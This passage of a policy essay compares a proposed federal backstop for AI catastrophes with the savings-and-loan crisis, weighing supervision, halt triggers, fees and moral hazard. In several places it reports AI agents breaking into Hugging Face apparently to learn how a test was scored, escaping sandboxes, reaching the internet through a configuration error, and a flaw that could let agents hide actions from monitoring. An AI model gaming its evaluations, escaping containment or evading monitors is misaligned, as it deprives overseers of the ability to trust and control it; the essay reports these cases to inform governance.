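AI developers would not have government-guaranteed funding, as thrifts did, unless the state backed their debts, but the activity covered by the backstop could grow as fast as insured deposits did. The FDIC limited the growth of the weak savings banks it kept open in the 1980s. An AI program could similarly limit how widely a developer may deploy a model until outsiders have tested it, and charge a monthly fee based on usage instead of a single fee per training run.

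### A supervisor short of staff and measurements

The Bank Board's examiners were badly paid and had to rely on accounts that concealed losses. The United States has no comparable federal supervisor for frontier AI, and CNA describes its policy as built mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. A new agency would have trouble hiring testers. Anthropic took in about $6.6 million of revenue per employee in the year to September 2026, so it could outbid the government for almost any tester it wanted, as thrifts once outbid the Bank Board for examiners.

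Measurement is the harder problem, because an AI system may itself interfere with the tests used to assess it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in an August report that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. Thrift owners also learned to produce what examiners checked for, by lending developers the money to pay the interest on their loans, but the loans themselves could not tamper with the examination.

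METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, later found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

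Anthropic similarly warns investors that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify which of a model's abilities to restrict, and that once AI systems build their successors, new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but provides much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

Weaknesses are easier to test for in AI systems than they were in thrifts. A thrift examiner could not stage a property slump to see which loans survived, but Trout points out that engineers can stress-test a live AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with an early nuclear plant. OpenAI ran such a test during its September pause, when it set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used.

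An evaluator's independence matters as much as its skill. Anthropic's draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. The thrift industry also paid for its own examinations, but a worse problem was that thrifts owned the regional banks that supervised them and could switch to a more lenient state regulator. A developer that could choose its evaluator and drop one that was too strict would have much the same freedom to avoid strict oversight.

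Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that developers form a mutual insurer to enforce standards, review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Like the thrifts, developers would own their supervisor, but they would pay for one another's disasters, whereas taxpayers absorbed most of the losses that the thrifts' supervisors failed to prevent. This would work best for disasters the pool could cover. For larger ones, members would have the same reason as any other insured party to leave the problem to the state.

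### No rule that forces action

The Bank Board could leave an insolvent thrift open for years because no law required it to act. AI clearly lacks such a law too, and the events of 2026 show what takes its place.

OpenAI has twice paused its own frontier training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for the pause, the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's safety rules. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according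 to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a setback for safety while its rivals keep going, but weaker evidence that it would do so if stopping threatened its survival. OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when it had fixed enough.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a binding pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. thezvi reads the October filing as confirming that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but won't slow down alone. The fear of slowing down alone is reasonable, since a developer that stops may lose its customers to a less careful one. Sound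 thrifts in Texas faced similar pressure when insolvent competitors bid up deposit rates. This pressure is the best argument for a rule that binds every developer at once.

The US government has shown that it can act quickly. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on June 12 because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. But the government was using a discretionary trade power, and no safety measurement required it to impose or lift the restrictions.

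Under the draft AEGIS Act, an evaluator would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk above the $1 billion or 50-person threshold, if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that Commerce could not act alone and that no other agency could order a halt.

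The draft makes very little mandatory compared with prompt corrective action, the 1991 bank rule. The evaluator's report has a deadline, but as the draft is described, Commerce doesn't have to seek a court order, and the judge doesn't have to grant one. Prompt corrective action starts with mild restrictions while a bank still has capital, whereas the draft's standard of "imminent" catastrophe leaves almost no time for intermediate steps. Court review does protect a developer from a mistaken or political shutdown, though, a serious concern after the events of June. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the government power to halt dangerous deployments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than that bill. According to Mondaq, none of the competing proposals is likely to advance soon.

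#### What could replace the capital ratio

A capital ratio works as a trigger because it is a number that every bank must report and that falls, however imperfectly, before the bank fails. AI has no such number. A developer could be rich, fully insured and about to release a disastrous model. These are the likeliest substitutes:

| Trigger | What would happen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of private insurance | Public cover lapses if insurers refuse to renew the first layer | Insurers may leave for unrelated reasons, and they judge only the losses they would pay |
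| A dangerous ability | Training or release stops until safeguards pass an outside review | Tests miss abilities, and developers now write the levels themselves |
| A serious incident | Work stops after an escape or break-in until outsiders confirm the repair | Developers gain by not looking for incidents or not reporting them |
| A bond price or safety score | Restrictions tighten as the price rises or the score falls | Few investors would trade the bonds, and the score inherits the flaws of the tests |
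| A missing evaluation | No wider release until the developer produces a current one | A developer may produce a worthless one on time |

Incidents and missing evaluations look the most usable. An incident has already happened, so nobody has to agree on its probability, and outsiders can sometimes confirm it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and each organization can check its own records. A missing evaluation is even easier to establish. The developer is responsible for supplying one, just as a bank must produce accounts and cannot stay open by claiming its capital is hard to measure.

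Escalating restrictions like those of 1991 might therefore begin with a freeze on wider release when an evaluation is late. A serious escape would halt training until outside reviewers had verified the fix, and repeated failures would take the model out of use. AI Frontiers suggests a similar sequence for paying out on its bonds, in which a measured event locks up the money at once and a court decides liability later. If closure followed the same order, the halt would take effect before anyone could contest it. This would sometimes stop safe work, so the rule would need a quick appeal process.

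#### What closing would mean

Closing a thrift meant taking over its assets and paying its savers. A government could "close" an AI developer in at least three ways, with very different effects.

The simplest option is to end the developer's cover. This removes a subsidy, but the developer can keep operating, and anyone its models harm goes uncompensated unless the government relents. Ending cover alone would therefore hurt the victims more than the owners.

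Halting training stops the developer from building something more dangerous but leaves its existing models in use. It can also be expensive. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity it has ordered is ready. If a pause left that capacity idle for 11 days, the company would lose about $1.1 billion, though it could reduce the loss by using some of the capacity to serve customers. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that such commitments create a powerful incentive not to pause.

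Withdrawing a model stops the systems that are already doing harm, but it also cuts off everyone who relies on them. Because so many businesses rely on the same three suppliers, a regulator might hesitate to withdraw a leading model for the same reason officials hesitate to let a large bank fail. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people have copies and nobody can withdraw it.

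An AI supervisor would have an easier job than the FSLIC in one respect. The FSLIC could not close thrifts because it could not afford to pay their depositors, whereas an AI supervisor would need legal power and good information to order a developer to halt, but no large fund. The burden would fall on the developer and its customers, who can be expected to lobby against a halt.

### An insurer that gains by hiding losses

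The Bank Board's accounting rules let officials avoid recording losses that had already happened. AI disasters would be harder to conceal, because people would notice a power failure or an epidemic even if no one had recorded a loss.

Officials could more easily hide the danger beforehand. A promise to pay for a future catastrophe costs nothing this year, however large the risk, and usually no catastrophe will follow when an official plays down an escape or grants another extension. Officials are more tempted to hide the danger when the government also wants the industry to grow. The Bank Board both promoted and supervised thrifts, and CNA says that the Trump administration's approach is meant to sustain an AI boom.

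The government could also hide a loss by refusing to pay for it. If an official had to certify that AI caused a disaster, as the Treasury secretary certifies terrorist attacks, refusing would save the government money. AI's role in a cyberattack could also be much easier to dispute than a bombing. Whether this condition recurs depends on how Congress designs the backstop. Congress could reduce the temptation to hide losses by charging the backstop's estimated cost to the budget every year and by making a body that doesn't promote the AI industry responsible for certifying disasters and publishing incidents.

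### Strangers, runs and a single enormous loss

The victims of an AI disaster are strangers to the developer, so unlike insuring depositors, compensating them removes no check on its risk-taking before the accident. Victims can sue afterwards, and a backstop would weaken the threat of lawsuits only if it limited their claims against the developer. The thrift system's moral hazard came largely through its funding, so on this point the analogy overstates the danger of a backstop that pays only victims.

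The analogy with deposit insurance also overstates the benefit of an AI backstop. Deposit insurance can prevent losses by preventing runs, but a promise of compensation does not stop a model from escaping or a virus from spreading. The closest equivalent to a run would be the insurance freeze that Trout and colleagues fear after a first disaster. In their worst case, about $100 billion of direct damage could grow into a loss of several trillion dollars. Preventing that would be a strong reason for a backstop, but the scenario is drawn from the terrorism insurance market after 2001. Congress might also be able to deal with a freeze by stepping in after the disaster, as it did in 2002.

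The largest difference is in the losses. More than a thousand thrifts failed over ten years, and the insurer learned something from each failure about the next. AI might produce one enormous loss without smaller ones first. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States roughly $16 trillion, about a hundred times the cost of the thrift failures and 800 times a $20 billion industry pool. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic tells investors an AI catastrophe might exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry.

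At that scale the money matters less than prevention. Common Dreams argues that limited liability is justified only where society can insure, regulate or compensate for the harm a company does, and that only regulation beforehand works for an existential harm. The argument is persuasive for extinction, since no fund could compensate for it. But it goes too far for a $50 billion disaster, where compensation would greatly help the people harmed, and the article also asks Congress for financial backstops, among other measures.

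### The case for saying the promise aloud

Defenders of a backstop can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that it should be compared with the implicit guarantee that already exists. Trout wrote in 2024 that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse relief to victims of a major disaster, or to let a critical industry fail. If AI caused a blackout across ten states, Congress would pay. Developers know this, so they already have whatever protection the expectation gives them, without paying for it or meeting any conditions. An explicit guarantee could add a fee, inspections and the power to refuse cover, and so leave less moral hazard than the implicit one.

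This is a strong argument, but it combines two kinds of rescue. Rescuing a developer makes it less careful, but relief for victims doesn't by itself have that effect, because the developer can still lose everything it owns. The part about victims is therefore an argument about judgment-proof companies, which have too little reason to take care whether or not the government steps in.

An example shows what an explicit promise would have to contain. A developer can lose at most $5 billion from a disaster that would cost $100 billion. Extra care costs $10 million a year and halves the annual chance of disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, which reduces society's expected loss by $100 million a year.

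| Government's promise | What care saves the developer each year | Does the developer take care? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent and free | $5 million | No |
| Explicit, with a flat fee | $5 million | No |
| Explicit, with a fee equal to the expected public loss | $100 million | Yes |
| Explicit, with a flat fee and care required by an inspector who can stop the work | $5 million, plus the right to keep operating | Yes |

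A flat fee raises money but doesn't change the developer's behavior, which was also the problem with flat premiums for thrifts. A fee that varies with risk need not match the risk exactly to change behavior. In the thrift example, the range of the FDIC's present rates recovered only about a seventh of the gain from taking more risk. A fee that weak would still save this developer about $19 million a year for taking care, nearly twice what the care costs. The hard part is observing care, because the government can't reward it with a discount unless it can tell which developers take it.

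The reply holds only if, among other things, the explicit guarantee replaces the implicit one instead of adding to it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, officials protected all its depositors, although the written limit was $250,000. Similarly, a backstop capped at $100 billion could leave developers paying for a guarantee up to that amount and getting an implicit one above it for free.

Participation must also be compulsory, as Trout proposes, since otherwise the riskiest developers could refuse to pay the fee and still count on a rescue. The supervisor must be able to stop dangerous work as well as cancel cover, because a developer that loses its cover still has the government's unstated promise of a rescue. Developers must stay liable up to everything they own, or the program will give them protection they didn't have before.

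Trout would also give the program an expiry date, or make private companies take on more of the risk as they become able to. That would give Congress a regular occasion to check whether the program still did more good than harm, though Congress could simply renew it each time.

There is little evidence for the reply. The study of terrorism insurance found signs of moral hazard under an explicit federal guarantee, but the government charged nothing for that guarantee in advance, so the study doesn't test one that is priced and supervised. The thrift guarantee was explicit, priced and supervised, and it still failed, because premiums didn't vary with risk and supervisors could not or would not act. Putting a guarantee into law is an improvement only if the government also gets a fee, information and the power to stop risky activity, which it lacks under an implicit guarantee.

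### The seven conditions compared

| Condition in the thrift crisis | In AI | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A price blind to risk | Depends on design | Whether the fee changes when a developer takes more care |
| Funders with no reason to watch | Mostly absent | Whether the state guarantees developers' debts or displaces private insurers |
| Owners with little left to lose | Absent at leading developers for ordinary losses; present for harms above their worth and at developers in distress | Whether owners stay liable for all they have, and whether a supervisor acts before a weak developer gambles |
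| Fast growth on guaranteed money | Guaranteed money absent; growth in insured activity depends on design | Whether fees and limits keep up with use |
| A supervisor short of staff and measurements | Present | Whether outside evaluators have access, skill and independence from the developers they test |
| No rule that forces action | Present | Whether incidents or missing evaluations trigger a halt without anyone's permission |
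| An insurer that gains by hiding losses | Depends on design | Whether the budget shows the cost early and a separate body reports incidents and certifies disasters |
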